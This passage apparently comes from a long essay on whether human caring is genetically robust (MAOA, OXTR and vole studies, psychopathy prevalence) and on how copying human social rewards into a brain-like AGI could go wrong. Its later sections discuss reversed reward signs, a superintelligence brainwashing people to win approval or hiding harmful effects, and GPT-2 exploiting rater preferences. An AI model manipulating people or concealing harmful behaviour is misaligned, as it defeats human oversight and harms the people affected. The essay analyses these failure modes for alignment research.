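In the same issue of the journal, Brett Haberstick and colleagues reported finding no such interaction in 3,356 white and 960 black American men. The British study *Interplay between genome-wide implicated genetic variants and environmental factors* later found no interaction in males either, and reports that the largest study in Byrd and Manuck's collection had also found none. Three supportive studies listed in *Underlying Mechanisms of Gene–Environment Interactions in Externalizing Behavior* had only 399, 398 and 114 participants, and the first two used the same group of New Zealanders.

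We would expect positive results in small studies and null results in large ones if researchers and journals tend to leave small null results unpublished. A meta-analysis of the published studies would then have the same bias. Defenders of the interaction can reasonably reply that large studies often measure maltreatment crudely, by asking adults a few questions about their childhood, whereas the Dunedin team had observed the families at the time. The interaction could still be real, but it is probably much weaker than it first appeared, and it concerns antisocial behaviour rather than callousness.

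### The "warrior gene" in court

Journalists and some scientists began to call MAOA the "warrior gene". The nickname makes it easy to confuse the rare mutation with the common variant. The review *From warrior genes to translational solutions* traces the renewed interest in the enzyme to the Dutch family with the rare mutation, but the version lawyers have presented in court is the common one, which more than a third of the Dunedin men had.

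In 2009 an appeal court in Trieste, Italy, took a year off the sentence of Abdelmalek Bayout, who had stabbed a man to death, partly because tests showed that he had the low-activity version of the MAOA gene. The same year, Bradley Waldroup stood trial in Tennessee for killing his wife's friend and attacking his wife. An expert for the defence testified that he had the low-activity version and had been abused as a child. The jury convicted him of voluntary manslaughter instead of murder, so he avoided a possible death sentence.

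Even if the interaction with maltreatment is real, it describes an average difference between groups, so it cannot show that a particular man would not have acted violently if he had inherited a different version of the gene. The evidence could also harm a defendant, since a judge who believes that a man's genes make him violent may want to keep him in prison longer. Vassos and colleagues conclude that the genes they reviewed should not be used to predict who is dangerous.

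### A vole gene for monogamy

The best-known candidate gene for bonding came from studies of voles. It encodes a receptor for vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while montane and meadow voles usually do not, and the species have different amounts of this receptor in several brain regions. The gene itself is about 99% identical in all three species, but prairie voles have a long repetitive stretch of DNA just before it that the other two lack. Researchers proposed that this stretch changes where the brain makes the receptor and thereby makes the animals monogamous.

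Experiments seemed to confirm this. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to part of the forebrain in male meadow voles, and the males came to prefer their partners to strangers. In 2007 *High variability and non-neutral evolution of the mammalian avpr1a gene* described the receptor gene as one of the best examples of a single gene with a large effect on behaviour.

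Sabine Fink and colleagues had already cast doubt on the theory in 2006. They looked for the repetitive stretch in a wider range of voles and other rodents, and found it in many species that do not form lasting pairs. The original comparison had involved only a few species. Prairie and meadow voles differ in thousands of places in their DNA, and any of these differences would have matched their mating habits equally well.

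Differences among prairie voles have not provided clear support for the theory either. *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* reports that studies disagree about how the length of the stretch relates to receptor levels and to bonding. Single-letter differences near the gene predict receptor levels in the cortex better than the length of the stretch does. In *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, differences in the males' social behaviour were not heritable and were only weakly associated with receptor density.

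Lim's finding can still be right. The experiment showed that a large change in the amount of receptor in one part of the brain can change whom a vole prefers, without showing that the repetitive stretch causes such a change in nature.

### Generosity and empathy in humans

Humans have repetitive stretches of DNA near their version of the same gene, AVPR1A. In 2008 Hasse Walum and colleagues studied one of these stretches in Swedish twins and their partners. Of the men with two copies of one version, 34% reported a marital crisis in the past year, compared with 15% of men with none. Few men had two copies, so a small number of troubled marriages could have produced much of the difference. Reviews such as *The Molecular Basis of Love* (2025) still repeat the finding.

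Richard Ebstein's laboratory in Jerusalem linked generosity to variants of AVPR1A, and then to variants of the oxytocin receptor gene, OXTR. Israel, Lerer and colleagues (2009), in *The Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Contributes to Prosocial Fund Allocations*, had 203 people play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Of 16 variants in or near the gene, three were associated with giving, and one of these remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. That variant was also associated with giving in a second group of 98 people.

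Apicella, Cesarini and colleagues (2010), in *No Association between Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Gene Polymorphisms*, tested this variant and eight others in 684 Swedish twins. Each twin divided 100 kronor (about $15) with a charity for homeless people, and also played the trust game as both investor and partner. None of the 36 tests in the main analysis was significant at the 5% level, though about two should have been by chance. Each copy of the variant from the Jerusalem study changed giving by an estimated 1.6 kronor, with a margin of error of about 4.5. The results might differ because the Swedes gave to a charity and the Israelis to a person, but a gene for generosity should affect both kinds of giving.

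Another OXTR variant, rs53576, has been studied for longer in research on empathy. Huetter, Bachmann and colleagues (2016), in *Association of a Common Oxytocin Receptor Gene Polymorphism with Self-Reported ‘Empathic Concern’*, found that it was associated with overall empathy scores in 421 German blood donors. But meta-analyses have had mixed results. In 2014 Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and Marinus van IJzendoorn pooled 82 studies of rs53576 and a second OXTR variant, covering personality, social behaviour, mental illness and other outcomes. They found no overall effect of either variant. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Association of Oxytocin Receptor Gene (OXTR) rs53576 Polymorphism with Sociality*, found that rs53576 was associated with a small difference in how people respond to others in general, but found no difference in their close relationships.

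The two results are compatible if the variant has a very small effect on sociability and none on most other things, or if the small difference arose because null results went unpublished. Neither possibility supports a strong effect on caring. Yet *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity*, a review from September 2026, still discusses several OXTR variants as candidates.

Research on oxytocin itself followed a similar course. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that men who had sniffed an oxytocin spray were more trusting with money. Of the 29 who received oxytocin, 45% invested the maximum, compared with 21% of the 29 who received a placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original team, repeated the experiment with 677 men, using a plan registered in advance. Overall, oxytocin did not increase trust.

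### How many people such studies need

Simple arithmetic explains most of these failures. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a variant that explains a small share of the differences between people, the number of people needed is approximately

(threshold + margin)² ÷ share of the differences explained

The threshold is the number of standard errors from zero at which a result counts as significant, which is 1.96 for p = 0.05. The margin is 0.84 for 80% power. If a variant explains 0.02% of the differences in empathy, slightly more than the best estimate for any variant in Warrier's genome-wide study, a researcher needs (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.0002, or about 39,000 people, to detect it with that power. At the stricter genome-wide threshold of 5.45, the researcher needs about 200,000.

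| Sample | People | Chance of detecting the variant at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and colleagues, first group | 203 | 5.5% |
| Median study in the review by Vassos and colleagues | 317 | 5.7% |
| Huetter and colleagues | 421 | 6.0% |
| Apicella and colleagues | 684 | under 7% |
| Li and colleagues, general sociality | 4,955 | 17% |
| Needed for 80% power | 39,000 | 80% |

If the variant had no effect at all, each of these studies would still have a 5% chance of a significant result. A positive result from 317 people is therefore almost no evidence for such a variant. The estimated effect is also bound to be too large, because a variant must appear to explain at least 1.2% of the differences to reach significance in a sample of that size, which is 60 times the true figure. About a quarter of the significant results would have the wrong sign, so that the "kind" version would look like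 the callous one.

Interactions are harder still to detect. If half the people in a study were maltreated, detecting a difference in a gene's effect between the two halves takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in everyone. It takes even more if maltreatment is rarer.

Vassos and colleagues reviewed research on violence and aggression up to 2011 and found 185 studies of 31 genes. Half reported a significant association in at least part of their sample. If each study had run a single test and the true effects were tiny, about 6% should have found an association with samples this small. But most teams could choose among several variants, outcomes and subgroups, and a team that runs 14 independent tests has a slightly better than even chance of at least one false positive.

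Vassos and colleagues pooled the results for each variant and found none significantly associated with aggression or violence in their main analyses. A few associations appeared in subgroups, including one for MAOA in men with a history of violence, but the reviewers had run so many comparisons that they expected some by chance. For the three variants whose power they reported, including the one in MAOA, the pooled samples had a better than 95% chance of detecting a version that raised the odds of violence by more than 20%. The review is therefore good evidence against moderate effects of these variants, but it could easily have missed tiny ones. It also did not test interactions with maltreatment.

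The largest tests since then have not supported the method. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues examined 18 popular candidate genes for depression in samples of up to about 443,000 people. As a group, the genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes chosen at random, and there were no convincing interactions with stressful experiences. Tielbeek's genome-wide study also identified FOXP2 rather than any of the leading candidates for aggression. This is weaker evidence against MAOA than it seems, because genome-wide studies often leave out the X chromosome, where MAOA is located, and do not directly measure repeats like the one near it.

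### Common variants and rare mutations

If the low-activity version of MAOA eliminated concern for others, more than a third of the Dunedin men would have been callous. The common versions of OXTR and AVPR1A are also far too widespread to have such an effect, and large studies suggest they are unlikely to have even moderate effects. In this respect, human caring is robust to ordinary variation in these genes.

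The failures are much weaker evidence about rare mutations. A candidate-gene study usually reads only a few common variants, so it would miss a disabling mutation elsewhere in the gene even if a participant had it. A study of a few hundred people would probably not include anyone with such a mutation anyway. The Dutch family shows that a rare mutation can have a large effect on behaviour even when common variants of the same gene have little or none.

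Geneticists found that family because the men had an intellectual disability and violent outbursts, and because a worried relative asked for a test. A man who lacked only the reward for other people's happiness might show neither sign, so his mutation could easily go unnoticed.

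## How rare severe lack of caring is, and whether development is buffered

Researchers can count callous people without knowing what made them callous. The share of people who lack concern for others depends partly on how easily caring fails to develop, but also on where researchers set the cutoff and how large the disturbances to people's development were.

### Surveys outside prison

In one of the most careful counts, *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), Jeremy Coid and colleagues assessed 638 people in Britain aged 16 to 74. They used the screening version of Hare's checklist, which has 12 items and a maximum score of 24. They estimated that 0.6% of the household population would score 13 or more, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. In a sample of this size, 0.6% is about four people.

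Thirteen is a lenient cut-off. Assessors in prisons commonly require a score of 18 for psychopathy and treat 13 as a sign of a milder, "subclinical" form. A household survey also leaves out prisoners, but fewer than 0.2% of British adults were in prison at the time. Even if one prisoner in six was psychopathic, including them would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the total.

Other surveys have found many more psychopaths. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies with 11,497 participants. The rates ranged from 0 to 21%, with a combined estimate of 4.5%. The combined rate was 1.2% in studies that used a version of Hare's checklist (confidence interval 0 to 3.7%) and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

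The choice of participants mattered at least as much as the choice of instrument. The combined rate was 1.9% in samples from the general community, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations, such as managers and advertising workers, though the last figure comes from only 668 people in three studies. Psychopathy is probably not four times as common among students as in the general community. Students are young, and impulsiveness tends to fall with age, so some of them may only be going through a reckless phase.

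The definition of psychopathy also affects the rate, even when every participant fills in the same questionnaire. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) gave 682 people a standard personality inventory and translated the main theories of psychopathy into six definitions. Under most of them, a clinical psychopath had to score at least one standard deviation from average on three-quarters of the relevant traits. Across the six definitions, the rate was around 0.55%. For subclinical psychopathy, which generally required three-fifths of the traits, it was around 1.65%.

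Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that warnings about large numbers of psychopaths in society are alarmist, but a definition of psychopathy that requires many unusual traits at once will nearly always give a low rate. A man could be extremely cold toward other people and still not qualify because he is patient, modest and self-disciplined.

In *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025) gave a questionnaire measuring meanness, disinhibition and boldness to 289 adults recruited to match the US population. Total scores followed a bell curve, but the sample was too small to reveal much about the extreme end. If 1.2% of Americans were psychopaths, it would have included three or four. Disinhibition and boldness were associated with criminal behaviour, but meanness, the scale closest to a lack of caring, was not.

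A reasonable estimate is that roughly 1% of people have psychopathy as Hare defines it. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many people lack caring values, and that share could be higher or lower.

### A line across a continuum

The exact cut-off would matter less if psychopaths were a distinct kind of person, with a clear gap between them and everyone else. Guay, Ruscio, Hare and colleagues (2007) looked for such a gap in the checklist scores of 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States, in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*.

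One of their methods is, roughly, to rank the prisoners by how manipulative they are, divide the ranking at some point, and compare the average callousness of the men above and below it. They then repeat the comparison at other points along the ranking. If there are two kinds of prisoner, the difference is largest where the dividing point best separates them, so a graph of the differences has a peak. If the prisoners differ only in degree, the graph has no such peak.

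Lopsided scores can distort the graph, so the team also simulated two datasets, one in which prisoners were of two distinct kinds and one in which they differed only in degree. The real data looked like the second, both for the full checklist and for its main components. About five in six tests of this sort in psychology support a continuum over a category.

Guay and colleagues argue that flaws in sampling and analysis could explain why several earlier studies reported a distinct category. In one study, for example, researchers added 60 juvenile offenders to a sample made up mostly of ordinary schoolchildren. Mixing very different groups can falsely suggest that there are two kinds of people. Similarly, the heights of the children and staff at a nursery school would form two clusters, even though human height varies continuously.

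*The distribution of psychopathy among a household population* (Coid and Yang, 2008) uses the British survey to make a partial case for treating psychopathy as a category. The scores were close to a continuum, but social and behavioural problems rose steeply above a score of about 11.3. An estimated 3.6% of people scored above that point. Coid and Yang propose a diagnostic cut-off in this region. That may be useful in a clinic, but problems can rise steeply without there being a separate kind of person. Strokes, for example, become much more common at high blood pressures, although blood pressure varies continuously.

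The two British estimates, 0.6% and 3.6%, come from cut-offs less than two points apart on a 24-point scale. Some of the gap may reflect how the researchers weighted the sample, but how rare psychopathy appears depends heavily on the cut-off.

Guay and colleagues note that a trait can vary smoothly and still have distinct genetic causes, as intelligence does. Most people with a mild intellectual disability are at the low end of ordinary variation, whereas many people with a severe disability have a single genetic or chromosomal fault. If a few of the 4,865 prisoners had a comparable fault in their social drives, no peak would have appeared on the graph.

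### What a small shift does to the extreme

When a trait varies continuously, a small change in its average can greatly change the number of people beyond a distant cut-off. Suppose callousness follows a bell curve and the most callous 1.2% of people count as severely callous. The cut-off is then 2.26 standard deviations above the average. If everyone became more callous by half a standard deviation, the cut-off would be only 1.76 standard deviations above the new average, and 3.9% would be beyond it. With an increase of a full standard deviation, 10.4% of people would be beyond it.

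| Severely callous at first | After a shift of half a standard deviation | After a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| 1.2% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| 4.5% | 11.6% | 24.3% |

The smaller shift would change most people only a little. A woman who had been average would be colder than 69% of the original population, but she would probably still be devoted to her children. About 97% of people would stay on the same side of the cut-off, yet the number of severely callous people would more than triple. The share of severely callous people would also rise, from 1.2% to 3.0%, if the average stayed the same but the standard deviation grew by a fifth.

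These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and that assumption is least reliable at the extremes. The American questionnaire scores did follow one, but Coid and Yang needed a mixture of three other curves to describe the British checklist scores.

The calculation also shows why rarity can't establish that caring is robust. On the simplest model, the share of severely callous people depends on one ratio:

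distance from the average to the cut-off ÷ (sensitivity × typical size of the disturbances)

A ratio of 2.26 gives a share of 1.2%. If development were twice as sensitive but people's disturbances were half as large, the ratio and the share would be the same. A survey measures neither sensitivity nor the size of the disturbances, so it can't distinguish a robust value generator from a fragile one that has rarely been exposed to a large disturbance.

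### Waddington's valleys

Biologists can separate the two by deliberately disturbing development. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term "canalization" for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite differences in genes and conditions. He later pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. After a small push the ball rolls back to the bottom of its valley, but a hard enough push sends it over the ridge into another valley, where it reaches a different end point.

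In an experiment published in 1953, Waddington heated fruit fly pupae for a few hours, and some of them grew into adults that lacked a small vein in the wing. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring and repeated the process. Within about 20 generations, some flies lacked the vein even without being heated. The original flies must have carried genetic differences that could affect the vein but normally had no visible effect.

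Mutations can also expose hidden differences. Nearly all ordinary mice have the same number of a certain kind of whisker. Mice with the Tabby mutation have fewer, and the number varies from mouse to mouse. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist exposed hidden differences in fruit flies by reducing the activity of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Some of the flies developed misshapen eyes, legs or wings, and the type of deformity depended on their ancestry.

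A canalized trait changes less under a given disturbance than it would without buffering. Low variation alone doesn't show that a trait is canalized, since every child in a remote village may speak the same language only because none has been exposed to another. Testing for canalization therefore requires a known disturbance and a comparison between organisms with more and less buffering.

Greater variation after a disturbance does not prove buffering either. In 2004 the theoretical biologists Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner showed that it can occur without any special buffer. Selection removes variants that are harmful under the usual conditions, but it cannot act on variants that only have effects under new conditions. When conditions change, those variants all start to have effects at once.

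### Whether anyone has tested caring

There appears to be no experiment of this kind on caring, in people or in animals. The closest is the study in which prairie voles without an oxytocin receptor still formed partner preferences, but it tested bonding rather than concern, and only one genetic change. The main evidence that development buffers human caring is therefore that severe callousness is rare, but it would also be rare if most people's disturbances were small.

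The bell curve is some evidence against strong buffering, because people don't cluster at one level of concern the way mice cluster at one number of whiskers. However, psychologists deliberately choose questions on which people differ, and a total score from many such questions will often look like a bell curve. A coarser trait, such as caring about at least one other person, might be nearly as uniform as the number of whiskers, but surveys of psychopathy are not designed to measure it.

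Researchers could study disturbances that happen by accident, such as extremely premature birth. They might follow every child born before 28 weeks in one region and measure concern for others, attention and coordination at age ten. If development buffers caring, the children's concern should be much closer to normal than their attention and coordination. If prematurity is too large a disturbance to buffer, concern should vary more among these children than among others, and their genes should predict callousness more strongly. The main difficulty is that attention problems can look like indifference, so the researchers would need to tell the children clearly when someone was upset.

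### Why callous people exist

There are three main explanations for why natural selection has not made callousness even rarer, and they have different implications for fragility.

The first is that psychopathy is a disorder caused by harmful mutations, which selection removes about as fast as new ones arise. For a gene in which one damaged copy is enough to cause the disorder, the balance is approximately:

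share of people affected = 2 × mutation rate ÷ proportional loss of children

Suppose that one egg or sperm in 100,000 carries a new disabling mutation in a particular gene, and that affected people have a fifth fewer children than others. One person in 10,000 would then be affected (2 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.2), so it would take about 120 such genes to account for 1.2% of the population. Caring would be fragile in the sense that a mutation in any one of these genes could remove it.

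The second explanation is that callousness is an alternative strategy. The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that selection can maintain a small number of cheats in a population of cooperators. Cheats do well when they are rare because most people are trusting. As cheats become more common, people grow warier and cheats have less of an advantage. For example, if cheats had 6% more children than cooperators when hardly anyone cheated, and this advantage fell by five percentage points for every 1% of the population that cheated, their share would settle at 1.2%. Mealey thought that this process explained only some sociopaths, and that others turn to cheating in response to a disadvantaged environment. In 2011 the psychologist Andrea Glenn and colleagues reviewed adaptive explanations of this kind alongside the view that psychopathy is a disorder.

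Byrnes is mildly sceptical of the strategy explanation. He argues that people learn the character of those they have lived with for years, so a cheat in a small band of hunter-gatherers would have had trouble hiding even if few others cheated. He also points out that sociopathy is about as common as schizophrenia and profound autism, which are unlikely to have been useful strategies. The first argument is reasonable, but a cheat could have moved between bands. The second is only suggestive, because conditions with different causes can be equally common.

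Byrnes prefers the third explanation, that sociopaths are at the extreme of ordinary variation in personality. Selection may maintain a mixture of bold and timid people, or of warm and cool ones, because each type does well when it is uncommon. Occasionally a child inherits an extreme combination of traits that benefits neither the child nor anyone else.

Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues used handedness to test whether psychopathy is a disorder, as Kara-Yakoubian (2022) describes in *Meta-analysis suggests psychopathy may be an adaptation, rather than a mental disorder*. Problems before or around birth seem to make people slightly less likely to be right-handed, and left-handedness is more common than usual in people with schizophrenia. If psychopathy also results from disturbed development, psychopaths should be less likely than other people to be right-handed.

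Pullman's team pooled 16 studies with 1,818 participants and found no overall difference in handedness between people with high and low psychopathy in the community, in prison or among psychiatric patients. Offenders with more interpersonal and affective traits tended to be right-handed more often, and those with more behavioural traits less often.

The result is mild evidence that at least the cold and manipulative side of psychopathy isn't a disorder. But handedness is a very indirect sign of disturbed development, and a mutation that affected only social drives might leave it unchanged. The sample was also modest, so even if half the participants had been psychopaths, the analysis could have reliably detected only a fairly large difference, such as 15% left-handed instead of 11%. More importantly, the result doesn't help distinguish an adaptation from the extreme of ordinary variation,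 because neither explanation predicts unusual handedness.

Studying the siblings of very callous people would be a better test. In 2016, Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues used Swedish records to show that siblings of people with mild intellectual disability tend to have below-average IQs, while siblings of people with severe disability have average IQs. This suggests that mild disability is mostly part of ordinary variation and that severe disability often has a separate cause. If extreme callousness is also mostly part of ordinary variation, the siblings of very callous people should be somewhat colder than average. If it results from new mutations, most of their siblings should be about average in warmth.

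The evidence is mixed. Essi Viding's study of seven-year-olds found that genes contribute strongly to high callousness, which fits the idea that it comes from ordinary variation, but the study's cut-off included far more children than the most extreme 1%. B.W., the boy with a malformed vmPFC, was far more callous than his siblings, so his case looks more like an isolated fault.

| Explanation | Siblings of the most callous people | Implication for fragility |
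|---|---|---|
| Harmful mutations | Mostly ordinary, if the mutations are new | A single fault can remove caring |
| Alternative strategy | Often callous, if the strategy is inherited | Depends on whether a single switch controls it |
| Extreme of ordinary variation | Somewhat colder than average | It usually takes many small changes in the same direction |

If callousness is an alternative strategy, shaped by selection as a complete and workable way of life, selection may have produced a developmental switch between caring and not caring. An error that flipped the switch could then remove someone's concern for others while leaving their intelligence and health intact. But the strategy could equally depend on thousands of genes, in which case no single error would have that effect.

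Ordinary variation best explains callousness in most callous people, because it fits both the continuum of callous traits and the many tiny genetic effects that genome-wide studies find. A few of the most extreme cases may still have a single cause.

### Changes that nobody has lived to show

All of these studies include only people who survived long enough to take part. About half of early miscarriages involve an abnormal number of chromosomes, so the studies miss many of the largest genetic changes. They may be especially likely to miss faults in the innate drives, because a fault that destroyed a social circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem might also stop a baby from feeding or breathing.

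Natural selection has also filtered the genes of people alive today. Parents who didn't care about their babies probably raised fewer of them, so people may seem robust to genetic differences mainly because selection has already removed the dangerous ones.

In 2016, Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues studied how the protein Hsp90 changes the effects of genetic differences on the shape of yeast cells. Hsp90 tended to reduce the effects of differences found in natural populations, as the buffering theory predicts, but it tended to increase the effects of new mutations, which selection had hardly had time to remove. The researchers concluded that Hsp90 was not a general buffer. It looked like one because selection had allowed variants to persist when Hsp90 happened to reduce their effects.

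Natural selection could also have made human caring look more fragile than it is. If Mealey is right, selection has preserved some genetic variants because they make people callous, so these variants are more common in living people than random changes alone would make them. A survey of living people would then overstate how often a random fault removes caring.

New mutations are the closest we can get to an unfiltered sample. Each child has roughly 60 to 70 single-letter changes in its DNA that neither parent has, and on average about one of them is in the protein-coding part of a gene. Researchers could sequence many thousands of families and check whether children with more damaging new mutations are more callous than their siblings. Autism researchers have used this design successfully, but nobody seems to have applied it to callousness. This design would still miss children who died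 before anyone could measure their concern for others.

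## Errors in an engineered copy of human reward circuitry

A programmer who copied human social rewards into a machine could make mistakes that natural selection has had no chance to remove. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers the choice of reward function by far the most important way for programmers to influence what a brain-like AGI wants. He would base the reward function on Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

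An engineered copy of human reward circuitry could go wrong in at least five ways. A reward could have the wrong strength, be missing or have the wrong sign. The program could misjudge who counts as a person. The rewards could also be out of balance, so that one overwhelms another.

### What each error does to a simple agent

Suppose an agent chooses whatever gives it the most reward, and its reward is

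own gain + w × other person's gain

where a harm counts as a negative gain. If w is 0.30 and the agent can gain 10 by harming someone, its reward is 10 − 0.30 × harm. It therefore refuses once the harm exceeds about 33.

| Value of w | What the agent does when it can gain 10 | Change to the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Refuses once the harm exceeds 33 | None |
| 0.27 | Refuses once the harm exceeds 37 | Two digits |
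| 0.00 | Never refuses | One digit |
| −0.30 | Never refuses, and would pay up to 3 to cause a harm of 10 | One minus sign |

The kind of error matters much more than how much of the code it changes. The change from 0.30 to 0.27 does the least damage, although it alters the most characters. If the possible harms were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the agent would accept 37% of them instead of 33%. It would accept all of them if a change to a single digit made w zero.

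A small error in strength can still matter a great deal when the same choice recurs. If the harm is always 35, an agent with w = 0.30 refuses every time and an agent with w = 0.27 accepts every time. People differ, so some would still refuse, but a million copies of one program would all accept. A value of 0.30 is not safe in itself either, because an agent that could gain 1,000 would accept harms of up to about 3,333.

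Suppose w is correct but the program fails to recognise 5% of people as people, so w is effectively zero for them. The average w across the population is then 0.285, which is closer to the intended 0.30 than 0.27 is. A tester who measured only the average would think this the milder of the two errors, even though it would leave 50,000 people in a city of a million with no protection.

### The nearest human cases

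| Error | Nearest human case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strength | Ordinary variation in callousness; low arousal, if Byrnes is right about sociopathy | Low arousal also affects attention and learning |
| Missing reward | None confirmed | Some callous children may have this fault, but no test can identify it |
| Reversed sign | Pleasure in an enemy's pain; people who enjoy cruelty | Nobody is known to have a reversed response to everyone from birth |
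| Wrong test for a person | Dehumanising outsiders; treating a doll as alive | People can learn and unlearn both |
| Wrong balance | A strong wish for admiration with little sympathy | There is no clear case of sympathy overwhelming respect for others' wishes |

The human evidence is most useful for predicting the effects of making a reward too strong or too weak. Most people care about others despite many small inherited differences, which is some reason to expect that an engineered reward 10% too weak would not by itself produce a sociopath.

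The evidence about a missing reward is much less reassuring. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulation, removing one reward term ended all helping. Nobody knows how the same deletion would affect a child.

There is also no good human example of too much sympathy. People with Williams syndrome may just have an unusual liking for social contact, and people who have given a kidney to a stranger don't force happiness on others.

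### Getting the moral circle wrong

Byrnes describes two opposite mistakes about whom an AGI cares for. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. Or it might care about too much, and spend resources that could have gone to humans on the "welfare" of teddy bears.

He thinks people's inborn detectors for other humans reliably lead them to care about family members and reliably don't lead them to care about bacteria. Flies and bees are in between. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that his friends have started to.

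Byrnes speculates that realistic statues generally seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until roughly 1300 to 800 BC, which would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols. This idea has little support beyond the odd behaviour it explains. If it is right, the same innate detectors can lead to very different moral circles in different cultures, and an engineer who copied the detectors perfectly could still get the wrong moral circle.

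For an AGI, Byrnes would build the detectors with ordinary machine learning, which can already recognise human speech. He leans towards tuning them to people and not animals. The AGI would then treat animals well to the extent that people want it to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. This is weak protection for animals, since much of the harm people do to them happens when treating them well would require a sacrifice.

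Detectors for faces and voices might also miss people whom the AGI never sees or hears. An AGI that plans a hospital's budget would encounter most patients only as rows in a spreadsheet. Humans learn to feel for absent people, and the AGI would need to learn something similar.

The agent would also have a motive not to learn to think of its victims as people. In the simple example, an agent that gains 10 by causing a harm of 100 ends up with a reward of −20 if it thinks of the victim as a person, and +10 if it doesn't. Byrnes expects people to look away from suffering for much the same reason. A person test that works in the laboratory could therefore become less accurate as the agent learns which ways of thinking bring more reward.

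### Too much sympathy

Making sympathy stronger is not always safer. Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward on its own to produce an agent that tries to maximise pleasure and minimise displeasure, whatever people think about it. Such an agent might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or even kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He thinks Approval Reward restrains this tendency in humans by making them proud to respect other people's preferences and follow social norms.

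Adding approval to the example shows how the balance could fail:

reward = own gain + w × other's pleasure + v × other's approval

Suppose drugging a man would raise his pleasure by 100, lower his approval by 60 and bring the agent no other gain. If w is 0.30 and v is 0.60, the total is 30 − 36 = −6, so the agent does not drug him. If a programmer raises w to 0.40 as a precaution, the total becomes 40 − 36 = 4, and the agent drugs him.

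Byrnes argues that a workable balance exists. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without overriding everything else. He calls the right setting "an open question".

The argument doesn't show how wide the workable range is, or that it stays fixed. In the example, w has to be below 0.36 to protect the man. If the agent invents a drug that adds 1,000 to his pleasure and its disapproval stays at 60, w has to be below 0.036. But an agent with so little sympathy would accept a gain of 10 for itself even if it caused someone else a harm of about 278. A balance that works for a weak agent could fail once the agent becomes more capable. Byrnes could reply that a more extreme act would also provoke more disapproval, and that pride in one's principles may work more like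 a firm rule than a term in a sum.

Approval Reward has its own weakness because an agent can get approval by changing the people who give it. Byrnes worries that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash humans into adoring it. He presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest largely because they can imagine getting caught, but a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever detect. The optimist points out that people also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and they are surely not hoping to manipulate a cartoon character.

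Byrnes concludes that principled motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system is set up correctly. The human evidence for this is thin. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore, but Lee's power was far from absolute. An exact copy of human rewards could fail in a superintelligence even if the programmers made no errors.

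### A reversed sign at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a real case of a reversed reward. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue pieces of text in ways that human raters liked. In simplified form, the training maximised

score − β × drift

The score reflected the raters' preferences. Drift measured how far the model had moved from its original way of writing, and the positive number β set the penalty for it. This penalty, called a KL penalty, helped keep the text natural.

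While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward the lowest possible score. The team had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested a safeguard like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

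The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argues that this type of fault could cause a "hyperexistential catastrophe", meaning an outcome even worse than extinction, in a much more powerful AI. The bug shows that a reversed sign can leave a system's abilities intact, but the output was so obviously wrong that anyone awake and looking would have noticed it. A reversed sympathy reward would be more dangerous in an agent clever enough to hide the effects.

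A less dramatic fault in the same project is closer to what might go wrong with Approval Reward. When GPT-2 learned to summarise news articles, raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences, perhaps because these were quick to check. Only 2.5% of the sentences in the final model's summaries were new. The model had learned to copy because the raters approved of it, which wasn't what its designers wanted. They thought that summaries written by people were better.

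Neither fault occurred in brain-like circuitry. GPT-2 had already learned to write by predicting text before it received this reward, and it had no innate drives that could combine or compete with sympathy.

### Narrow training with broad effects

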